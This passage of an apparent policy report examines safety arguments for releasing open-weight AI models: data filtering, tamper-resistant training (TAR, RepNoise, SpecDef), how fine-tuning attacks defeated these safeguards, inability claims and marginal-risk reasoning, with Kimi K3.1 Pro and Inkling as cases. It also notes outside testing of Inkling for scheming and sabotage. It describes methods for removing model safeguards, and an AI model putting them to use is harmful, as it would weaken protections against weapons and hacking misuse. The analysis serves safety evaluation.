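Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered it out of the training data for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. After phrase-level removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power, compared with about one 30th after whole-document removal. Phrase-level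 removal also did less damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology and made the model easier to train to refuse medical questions. The refusal result is reassuring because some earlier research suggested that a model needs knowledge of a subject to refuse questions about it reliably.

Their attack results are less favourable to whole-document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues used. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing it took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing a standard "unlearning" method applied after pretraining, while undoing phrase-level removal took 13 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues had found a more than tenfold advantage for whole-document filtering, but they compared it with different safeguards and used a different measure. The advantage may therefore depend heavily on how researchers test it.

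*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) makes filtering look weaker still. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text for models of up to a billion parameters. The largest filtered model then needed to train on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could. That is roughly 3,000 times less text than the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. Much of the difference probably comes from how recovery was measured, since a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style before it has learned many facts. A developer who reports how much training a filter withstands should therefore say what counted as recovery.

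Glarou and Jaggi also tried combining filtering with an update, once every 50 pretraining steps, that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens of further training to relearn the removed knowledge, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its general ability hardly changed. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, but 2.1 million tokens is still only about 0.01 per cent of the largest model's pretraining tokens.

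These results may not hold for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about 400 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few more in its prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Evo 2 and other biological models

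Developers of specialised biological models have already used filtering in released models. Evo 2, an open-weight model from the Arc Institute, a Californian non-profit research organisation, processes DNA sequences much as a language model processes text. Its developers left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. This made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

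Later tests suggest that such exclusions do not last against someone who can retrain the model. According to Maiwald and colleagues, another team improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities (those with both beneficial and harmful applications) by fine-tuning it on the kind of viral genomes its developers had excluded. No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so the team could not tell how much of the lost ability had returned.

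Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, closed this gap by training pairs of matching protein models, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As in the medical studies, filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in the larger models, and it barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost less than $80 in chip time.

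Recovery did cost more for larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. Most of the data is already in public databases, so they do not count the work of finding it, and the argument that data will be the bottleneck is weak for this kind of model. The argument may be stronger for unpublished data, because they found that models that had not seen a family of viruses did not become good at it by learning from other families. Restricting access to new data could therefore work where filtering alone does not. Their tests measure how well a model makes predictions about viral proteins, and they say no established method converts this into a level of biological risk.

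### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which was weak at hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

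*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that during further training, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company traced the improvement to security material in the "mid-training" data, which a model sees between pretraining and the final stages, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages, kept the general programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained on everything.

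The comparison used an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel and Node.js, a widely used tool for running web applications. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choice with the usual protections switched on. The unfiltered version passed 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model 81.0 per cent. K3 had passed 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

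Removing the data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. An attacker working on a private copy of a program can also make far more than three attempts, which would probably narrow the difference.

Outside testing confirms that the released model is highly capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three new simulated networks, the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026. No open-weight model had reached that level before, although neither model completed the hardest network. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that AISI used Kimi as released, that the model refused nothing, and that a successful attack cost about $42. An attacker would not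 have to fine-tune the model to get this performance.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether further training would restore the missing skill, but there are reasons to expect it would. The filtering apparently began only after K3's pretraining, so whatever K3 had already learned about security is probably still in the weights. Security training also helped the CT0 model, though it hardly helped gpt-oss.

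### Comparing the evidence

| Source | Largest model (parameters) | What the developers left out | Training needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Text related to biological threats | More than 10 times that for later safeguards; models withstood 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical text | 1.5 to 13 times that for unlearning |
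| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medical text | About 100,000 tokens, or 2.1 million with suppression |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Less than $80 of chip time |
| Moonshot AI | About 3 trillion | Security data after pretraining | No published test |

*Deep Ignorance* is a much better experiment than Moonshot's. It filtered all of the training data, attacked the models in several ways and published them, so other researchers can repeat the tests. But it studied small models that nobody would choose for serious work, and it used a multiple-choice test of facts. Moonshot's comparison involves one of the most capable models that anyone can download, and a task close to what a real attacker would do. Few developers have published any such comparison. But Moonshot's is one pair of scores on a private test, and outsiders cannot repeat it without the unfiltered version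 of the model.

The two cases also support different kinds of claim. Deep Ignorance presents evidence that a model lacks certain knowledge and still lacks it after a small attack. Moonshot can't claim that its model is unable to help an attacker, because its own figures show that the model can exploit four out of five recent flaws.

### Whether filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise facts much better than general tendencies. A model can learn a precise fact only from a small share of documents, but it can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, from almost anywhere. This might explain why other teams that filtered toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour.

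Hacking seems to fall somewhere between the two. Exploiting a flaw takes some specialist facts, but also the ability to read unfamiliar code, form a theory about how it fails, test that theory and try again. Every developer of a coding assistant trains for those abilities. If Moonshot removed most of the security data, the rise from 33 to 81 per cent came largely from better general programming, and no filter could prevent it without ruining the product. But K3 may instead have learned a lot about security in pretraining and become able to use it only later, or the filter may have missed a lot. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to pretrain two copies of a large coding model, one with security material and one without, which would be extremely expensive.

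Biology, too, takes reasoning as well as facts. gpt-oss was weak at working out why an experiment had failed, not at recalling facts. If such troubleshooting is the main obstacle for an attacker, filtering out facts does not make it harder, and better general reasoning may eventually overcome it. Rathi and Radford also consider filtering hard to get right for dual-use information, though they still think it safer than the alternatives available today. They suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users the full one. An open-weight developer could similarly publish the filtered version and host the full one, so that vaccine researchers would not lose a useful tool.

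AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not extending the frontier of hacking ability through open weights. Moonshot did not argue that its model was harmless, but says it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and AISI's results fit this. The filter lowered Kimi's score on Moonshot's test by only 9.5 points, but without it Kimi would have beaten DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 per cent and is ahead of the released model. Further training that restored half of the lost points would be enough to close the gap.

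## Tamper-resistant training: how strong an attacker must a safeguard survive?

Repairing a training-data filter means repeating pretraining. Adding a safeguard to the finished model, and training the model so that the safeguard survives fine-tuning, would take less compute. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much modification it survives. The best-known attempt is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) built it into Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and tested it against more attacks than earlier work had used. Other researchers still broke it by changing the tests slightly.

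### How TAR works

TAR starts from an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's processing of text on a hazardous subject. Fine-tuning would quickly undo this on its own, so Tamirisa and colleagues rehearse the attack during training. They fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measure how much of the hazardous subject the copy has recovered. They then adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less, and repeat the process 750 times with varying attack data. If *w* stands for the weights and *a*(*w*) for the weights after an attack *a*, the training minimises

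λ₁ · E[*T*(*a*(*w*))] + λ₂ · *R*(*w*)

*T* measures what the attacked copy has recovered, E is the average over the rehearsed attacks, and *R* measures damage to the model's handling of ordinary text. The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂ according to how much general ability to trade for resistance.

The choice of *T* mattered. An earlier method had trained the model to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell, so the attacker soon recovered. They instead rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked copy would spread its guesses evenly, and eventually it stayed uncertain for all 64 steps of the rehearsal.

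"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested a model protected with its training method, TAR, against 26 attacks, which lasted 500 steps by default. On WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25 per cent, the unprotected model scored 70.5. The protected model scored 28.1 before the attacks and 35.2 on average after them, while models protected with four other methods scored between 61 and 66 after the attacks. The biology version of TAR also lost 12.6 points on a test of general knowledge. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting hazardous knowledge. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for a model with ordinary refusal training.

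Despite the average of 35.2, the safeguard also clearly failed against some attacks. Six of the 26 pushed the biology score above 50 per cent, and the most successful reached 68, almost the level of the unprotected model. Tamirisa and colleagues report these results and suggest that later work could easily fix the weaknesses. An attacker needs only one method that works, so a safety case should use the score of 68 rather than the average.

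### What happened when others repeated the tests

The first version of Tamirisa and colleagues' TAR paper, from August 2024, claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The final version claims only hundreds. Between the two versions, Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks five times each for *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details of a training run. The TAR paper's scores fell within the range of the repeated runs, so the original measurements were probably accurate. However, the best run of each attack scored above 60 per cent, including two attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues had recorded as complete failures. Small changes to the training settings made the attacks succeed more consistently.

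Qi and colleagues also found that the hazardous knowledge was still in the weights. An early version of the protected model scored at chance in the official test format, but above 45 per cent when they asked it the same questions in a chat and read its full answers. An updated version fixed this flaw but had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions, and it regained most of its score after training on text that contained none of the hazardous material. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR mainly disrupts the first few steps of an attack, much the same fault that Tamirisa and colleagues had found in the earlier method and tried to remove.

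A second defence, RepNoise, did no better. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues broke it by repeating the same attack a few times, and found that training on 100 harmless examples could restore much of the harmful behaviour. The second finding is a problem even for a developer who claims only that well-meaning users will not remove the safeguard by accident.

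Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen defences, mostly newer ones published since 2025, and tested six of them on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They did not tailor the attack to the defence. They always trained on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three passes and measured the model's harmfulness at 21 points. In all 72 runs the protected model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one model, at the highest learning rate, all six defences ended within 0.013 of the score with no defence.

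The figure of 72 out of 72 overstates the problem because it counts even slight increases in harmfulness. One defence kept harmfulness low on one of the models throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable, which is what certain defences aim for. Still, most of the defences only delayed the attack. Zloczower and colleagues attribute this to the developer having to settle on a defence before release, while the attacker can examine the result before deciding how long to train. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that independent testers have confirmed tamper resistance for several hundred fine-tuning steps at best, though developers often report thousands.

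### Why slowing the attacker has limits

Many of these defences try to make harmful fine-tuning slow. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, ask how far that approach could go in principle. Fine-tuning works like walking downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. Where the surface curves sharply, a long step overshoots, so the attacker has to take short ones. Let *L* be a limit on how sharply the surface curves, *D* the distance from the released weights to the ones the attacker wants, and ε the error the attacker will tolerate. On a well-behaved surface, the best standard method needs about

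√(2*LD*²/ε)

steps to be sure of arriving. A defender who makes *L* a hundred times larger therefore makes this figure ten times larger. The formula describes the worst case, and a particular attack may need fewer steps.

Rosati and colleagues rely on curvature because they reject the defender's other two options, increasing *D* and trapping the attacker in a dip in the surface. A pretrained model is already close to most of the tasks that someone might fine-tune it for, and bad dips are rare and hard to find. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies a few of the numbers that determine a layer's strength and adds another layer to cancel the effect, so the model gives almost exactly the same answers as before. SpecDef takes seconds to apply. With a large enough multiplier, every attempt to retrain an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the hazardous material wrecked the model within a few dozen steps.

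They then prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this. An attacker who accepts a model up to *k* times as large can cut the defender's multiplier, *M*, to its *k*th root. A multiplier of one million falls to 1,000 when *k* is two and to 100 when *k* is three. The defender can keep raising *M*, but the resources the attacker needs grow much more slowly. In a test on a small model, raising *M* from 100,000 to 10 million increased the model size the attacker needed from four times that of the protected model to ten times. Even then, each training step took only 7.5 seconds, compared with 2.7 before.

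The proof depends on technical assumptions about how the network is built. It applies only to defences that work by slowing training down, so it does not rule out other safeguards, such as leaving knowledge out of the training data. Rosati and colleagues recommend their own method, SpecDef, only where there is no adversary, for example to stop users from removing a safeguard by accident. But SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, including the fine-tuning needed for the legal drafting assistant and the minority-language chatbot. The freedom to adapt a model is one of the main reasons for publishing its weights.

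They also retested older defences on the biology questions, at five learning rates. At four of these, TAR failed after an average of 66 to 126 steps, three to seven times as many as an unprotected model needed to reach the same score. It lasted about 500 steps at the slowest rate. The strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* passed 60 per cent after about 126 steps at the fastest rate, far fewer than the 10,000 in its developers' result. But their unfiltered model had scored only 50 per cent, so the retest probably taught the model new material close to the test questions rather than just restoring what filtering had removed. This discrepancy is another reason to state the attacker's data as well as the number of steps.

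### What a full inability claim has to state

A complete inability claim has the following form: no attacker with budget *B*, acting before time *T*, can raise capability measure *M* above threshold θ. (*M* is now a test score, not the multiplier above.) Claims about tamper resistance usually give *M* and some part of *B*. They rarely give *T*, and many leave θ to the reader. The budget needs at least six entries:

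- Computing, preferably as a cost or a total amount of calculation. A number of steps is ambiguous, because one step may cover 32 texts, 64 or any other number.
- Data, including how closely it matches the dangerous task. A hundred harmful questions and answers may be enough to remove refusals but would teach a model very little virology.
- Skill. SpecDef stops someone who follows a standard recipe, but it does not stop someone who understands why the recipe failed.
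- The number of attempts, because the attacker keeps the best result and discards the rest.
- Other models that can help, by writing training data, running the experiments or doing the parts of the task that the attacked model does badly. The list should include the released model itself, since anyone who downloads it can use it to work on its own safeguards.
- Time, meaning how long the attacker can keep working. This differs from *T*, the date after which the developer no longer makes the claim.

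Qi and colleagues cite burglary ratings for safes as a model of a properly limited claim. A TL-15 rating means that the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. That delay is useful to a shopkeeper because an alarm may bring the police. Someone who attacks downloaded weights works in private and sets off no alarm, so a delay is worth much less unless it makes the whole attack too expensive.

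Some developers limit the claim by excluding certain attacks. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) protect a model with an added component that blocks learning from harmful examples. They assume an attacker who has a single 80-gigabyte chip and about 100 such examples, and who does not delete, bypass or replace the component. They justify this exclusion by arguing that the provider would harden that part of the model, for instance by encrypting it, so that removing it would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. This may be reasonable for a partly protected release, but it does not apply to an ordinary open-weight model, because anyone who has the file can change any part of it.

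Published budgets vary enormously:

| Study | Attacker assumed or tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 26 attacks, 500 steps by default | Biology score averaged 35 per cent; highest was 68 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 steps, each attack run five times | Best run passed 60 per cent for all three original attacks |
| Rosati and colleagues | About 500 steps at five learning rates | TAR passed 60 per cent at four of the five |
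| Zloczower and colleagues | 9,000 harmful examples, three passes | Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs |
| Huang and colleagues | One chip, about 100 harmful examples | Harmful compliance stayed close to its original level |
| O'Brien and colleagues | About 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Filtered models resisted throughout |
| Wallace and colleagues | Seven-figure computing budget, expert staff, specialist data | OpenAI judged the model below High |

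The rows use different units and measure different harms, so they cannot be ranked. But they show that most tamper-resistance studies test safeguards only against attackers with few resources. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss could spend at least ten thousand times as much. If a developer used TAR in a safety case for a capable model, TAR's tests could support a claim that the model would resist a hobbyist, but hardly a criminal group with some savings.

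### Why failed attacks do not prove the claim

Let *S* be the highest score that any attacker within budget *B* could achieve with the model before time *T*. The developer claims that *S* is no higher than θ. Testers with the same budget try some attacks and reach a best score of *m*. *S* covers these attacks as well as any the testers did not think of, so *m* cannot exceed *S*. If *m* is above θ, the claim is false, but if *m* is below θ, the claim remains unproven, because *m* is only a lower bound on *S* and proving the claim requires an upper bound.

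Even a large number of failed attacks narrows this gap less than one might expect. Suppose that all 26 attacks on TAR had failed and were a random sample of what real attackers would try. The success rate could still be as high as 11 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An attacker who made ten independent attempts at that rate would have about a two-thirds chance of succeeding at least once. Real test suites are less informative than a random sample. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 attacks in the original TAR study used the same approach on the same data with different settings. Attackers also do not choose at random, because they can study the defence first.

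Testers also can't try every attack. A fine-tuning attack involves choosing the data, learning rate, training length and many other settings, and each combination needs its own run. People can also change a model without fine-tuning it, by merging it with another model or deleting parts of it, and researchers have hardly tested tamper-resistant safeguards against such changes.

Some failed attacks are nevertheless better evidence than others. Zloczower and colleagues plot the attacker's success against effort to see whether doubling the effort helps, a check borrowed from earlier research on attacks against image classifiers and similar systems. Few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. A curve that stays flat up to ten times the assumed effort is far more reassuring than one score at the end of 500 steps, although a flat stretch may be followed by a steep one. The evidence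 is also stronger if the testers are better equipped than the assumed attacker, as OpenAI's were, and if outsiders who would gain from breaking the safeguard have had time to try.

Only an argument about how the safeguard works could provide a true upper bound. A bank can calculate how long a random 40-digit code would take to guess because it knows how many codes there are. Nobody has a comparable way to count the routes from published weights to a dangerous model, and the main proof in this area, by Rosati and colleagues, favours the attacker. A developer who relies on inability is therefore making a judgement from experience, and should leave a safety margin large enough to cover attacks the testers missed.

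### Whether a finite budget is enough

No safeguard can survive an attacker with an unlimited budget, because that attacker could train a new model without safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker will not spend a significant fraction of what it cost to pretrain the protected model. Huang and colleagues reason in much the same way.

The argument is sound within its limits, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attacker could get the dangerous capability from another open model for $200,000. If breaking the safeguards on a new model costs $150,000, its release saves the attacker $50,000. If breaking them costs $300,000, the attacker will use the other model and the release saves nothing. Raising the cost to $3 million would add no protection. The safeguards therefore need to withstand an attacker who spends up to the cost of the cheapest alternative.

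This justifies a much larger attack budget than the studies test. An attacker who can spend anything short of the price of pretraining can afford far more than 500 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues justify that upper limit but test near the bottom of the range. To use the argument properly, a developer would have to estimate the cost of the attacker's cheapest alternative and test up to that amount. The alternative is often another open-weight model rather than a new one, which can lower the figure considerably, but the developer then has to show that the other model can do the same dangerous task.

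Treating the cost as one number is also a problem because attackers differ in resources and expertise. A government with plenty of chips and engineers may easily train its own model, while a small group with money but no expertise may be unable to do so however much it spends. The group's only real alternatives are models that others have already published, so a weakly protected release could make a great difference to it. The developer has to make the comparison separately for each kind of attacker it is worried about and base its decision on the widest gap.

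Sharing also changes the costs, as in METR's example of the biology start-up. The first person to strip a safeguard, perhaps a hobbyist who dislikes refusals, may spend $150,000, but anyone else can then download the altered model for free. *B* should therefore reflect what the best-equipped person willing to publish the result might spend, which may be far more than a would-be poisoner could afford.

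Finally, the argument limits only the harm that a release adds. If the alternative costs $200,000 and many dangerous people have that much, a safeguard that costs $200,000 to break leaves the world as unsafe as it was. A developer may fairly say that the release poses no marginal risk, but not that the model cannot help someone cause the harm.

### How an inability claim ages

A claim that is true at release can become false as attacks get cheaper, even if the weights don't change. If an attack costs $1 million at release and its price halves every year, it will cost $125,000 after three years and less than $1,000 after ten. In general, an attack that starts at price *C* and halves in price every *h* years will cost *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* years. If the safety margin is the starting price divided by the attacker's assumed budget, it lasts *h* × log₂(margin) years. With yearly halving,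 a tenfold margin lasts 3.3 years and a hundredfold margin only 6.6. If prices halve every six months, those periods are half as long.

Other ways for a determined attacker to get the capability also become cheaper over time, often for the same reasons. This makes the finite-budget argument easier to maintain, even as the absolute claim gets weaker. A developer who does not specify which claim they are making could appear to be right indefinitely while the danger grows.

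The real price of an attack also falls in jumps. Qi and colleagues posted their findings in December 2024, four months after the first TAR paper, and a safeguard claimed to resist thousands of steps now looked breakable in a fraction of that number. Chips had not become much cheaper in those four months, but somebody had looked for a weakness that had been there from the start. A smooth curve like the one in the example can account for cheaper computing, but it cannot predict when someone will publish a better attack. A better attack is probably the greater risk for a young defence that few people have tried to break.

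Once someone has found an attack, software can let others run it without understanding it, even if it took its inventors months to develop. Researchers also need such software to test safeguards. AI agents can supply some of the skill as well. Much of what Qi and colleagues did to break TAR consisted of repeating runs, varying the settings and working out why some attacks had failed. Coding agents can now do a good deal of that work, many times over in parallel. An estimate of the attacker's budget that relied on attackers being unskilled then shrinks to the price of computing and data. Agents may not help as much where the attacker lacks data that nobody has published, which is one reason to expect claims based on missing data to remain valid for longer than claims based on a difficult training problem.

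For these reasons every inability claim should carry an expiry date, as a hosted model's safety case does when it covers a fixed deployment window. A developer cannot withdraw published weights when the date passes, but the people who run external defences can use it to judge how long they have to prepare. An expiry date can also prevent a developer from reusing an old result to justify a new release.

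The developer should not set the date alone. It knows the model best, so it should have to publish its estimate of how fast the attack will get cheaper, with its reasons. But it has an interest in choosing whichever date makes its case look good, and that may be an early one. It could promise safety for six months, keep the promise, and leave everyone else to deal with a file that will be available for decades. A government institute or another evaluator that does not profit from the release is better placed to decide how long the protection has to last, because that depends on how quickly hospitals, software maintainers and DNA suppliers can prepare. The evaluator should also be able to bring the date forward when someone publishes a better attack. If the defences need four years and the margin will last for two, the developer's inability claim may be true but cover too short a period to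 justify the release.

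## Inkling: arguing from the models already available

A developer that cannot show that a model is harmless may still be able to show that publishing it adds little risk, given the models already available. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, used this argument for its first model, Inkling. It published Inkling's weights on 15 July 2026 and those of a lighter version, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio.

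Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* bases the release decision on whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready. Model safety covers the harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can get and run it, and what happens if someone removes its safeguards. The ecosystem is ready if the organisations that would face an attack can patch their systems early or catch the attack in progress.

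Inkling was not the strongest open-weight model when it came out. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) shows GLM-5.2 scoring higher on all ten reasoning and agentic tests with scores for both models. The company therefore mainly assessed whether releasing Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It accepted that trailing other models in dangerous skills did not by itself rule out added risk, because Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising and running it, might still make a harmful skill easier to use.

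### The tests and their results

The company's internal tests had three tracks. The first tested the models' knowledge of hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of misuse, including harmful actions by a model that can use tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. On every track, the company found both models similar to other open-weight models.

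Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in CBRN and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control, such as scheming and sabotage, and for signs that the model knew it was in a test.

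According to Thinking Machines, none of them found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what people could already do with open-weight models. Where safeguards were the relevant question, the company says, none found them meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models.

The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the CBRN and hacking tests. The fine-tuned versions gave no new help with the dangerous tasks and stayed comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond what those models already posed.

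Few developers report a test of this last kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published the results of adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines describes training Inkling only to remove refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. The Inkling study therefore shows what the model could already do once it stopped refusing, but provides little evidence about what capabilities an attacker could add with specialist data.

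Outsiders also have very little to check. The programmer Simon Willison remarked that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. The card contains no scores for CBRN or hacking. Its safety figures come from two public tests of how models respond to harmful and harmless requests. On the adversarial part of one test, FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78.0 per cent, compared with 36.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Thinking Machines says that refusals are not a durable safeguard once the weights are public. The most important evidence for the release decision is the comparison of versions without refusals, and readers have to trust the description of the results as "comparable".

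The company answered the second question briefly, writing that defenders were already contending with models at or above Inkling's level. This shows that Inkling would not present defenders with a new problem, but it does not show that they were coping with the models they already faced. In effect, the company answered both questions with the same comparison to existing models.

### What the argument compares

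Marginal risk is a difference between two futures:

marginal risk = *R*(release) − *R*(no release)

*R* is the expected harm over some period. The second term is the counterfactual, and it has to include whatever attackers would do without the new model, such as using an older one. If analysts expect 10 serious attacks a year without a release and 12 with it, the marginal risk is two attacks a year. It is also two if they expect 100 without the release and 102 with it. The subtraction removes the overall level of danger, so the marginal risk can be small even when the world is very dangerous.

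The result also depends on the baseline. The same model may add a lot to what someone can find with a search engine, a little to what a closed model offers through a monitored service, and nothing to what another open-weight model can do.

The idea entered the debate over open models mainly through Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were responding to studies that showed a model could produce dangerous information without asking whether the same information was on Wikipedia. They proposed six steps for each kind of misuse:

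1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

By this standard, six of the seven earlier studies that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed were incomplete. When they tried the method themselves, they found that fake sexual images of real people posed a considerable marginal risk that was hard to defend against. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, partly because attackers and defenders already had tools for this. That estimate is now badly out of date, since Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws and written working exploits.

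The method was not offered as a complete rule for releasing models. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted a stricter version. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater with public weights than without them, greater than the risk from other technologies and weaker AI models, and greater than the risk from weights that were already public. NTIA was advising on whether the government should restrict open models, and the third condition makes sense for that purpose because a restriction can do little about files people have already downloaded. At the time, NTIA supported developers' freedom to publish weights but recommended that the government monitor new models and keep the option of restricting them.

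NTIA used the third condition to judge whether a restriction would achieve anything, but a developer who borrows it for a safety case has to show that a system is acceptably safe. NTIA itself warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

### How small steps add up

Suppose that the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of some dangerous skill, and that every developer follows a rule that a new release may exceed the best open model by no more than 3 points. The first release can score 43 and the second 46. After *n* releases the level can be 40 + 3*n*, so eight releases can raise it to 64 without anyone breaking the rule. If experts had judged 60 unacceptable at the start, the seventh release could exceed that level by adding the same 3 points as each earlier one. Three developers who each publish a model every three months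 would make eight releases in about eight months.

A rule based on percentages allows risk to grow faster. If each release may add 10% to the existing risk, eight releases can multiply it by 1.1⁸, or about 2.1. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn of this exponential growth in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, and call judging each open release against the last a "slippery slope". The 2025 and 2026 editions of the *International AI Safety Report* raise the same concern.

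Forbidding any increase would not fully solve this problem, because tests are imprecise. On a test with 200 questions, two models scoring around 50 per cent need to differ by about 10 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing their answers question by question can narrow that margin, but a developer could still honestly report "comparable" results for a model that is 3 points more dangerous. Thinking Machines does not say how large a difference it would have counted as material.

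The starting level may also be too high. If a new model only matched DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's hacking test, it would pass the comparison even though it could exploit more than four in five recent software flaws.

Developers can also justify a release by predicting that others will publish similar models. If the best public model scores 60 and three companies each hold an unpublished model that scores 70, each may reason that one of the others will publish soon, so its own release adds no risk. If all three then publish, the best public score rises by 10 points, even though each company estimated its marginal risk at zero. Developers may be tempted to rely on such predictions because they are often right. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. A safety case can avoid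 this circularity by counting only models that are already public.

Each release may also speed up the next one. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that the company used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training. A comparison made on the day of a release leaves out this effect because the models it will help build do not exist yet.

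### When ease of use matters more than ability

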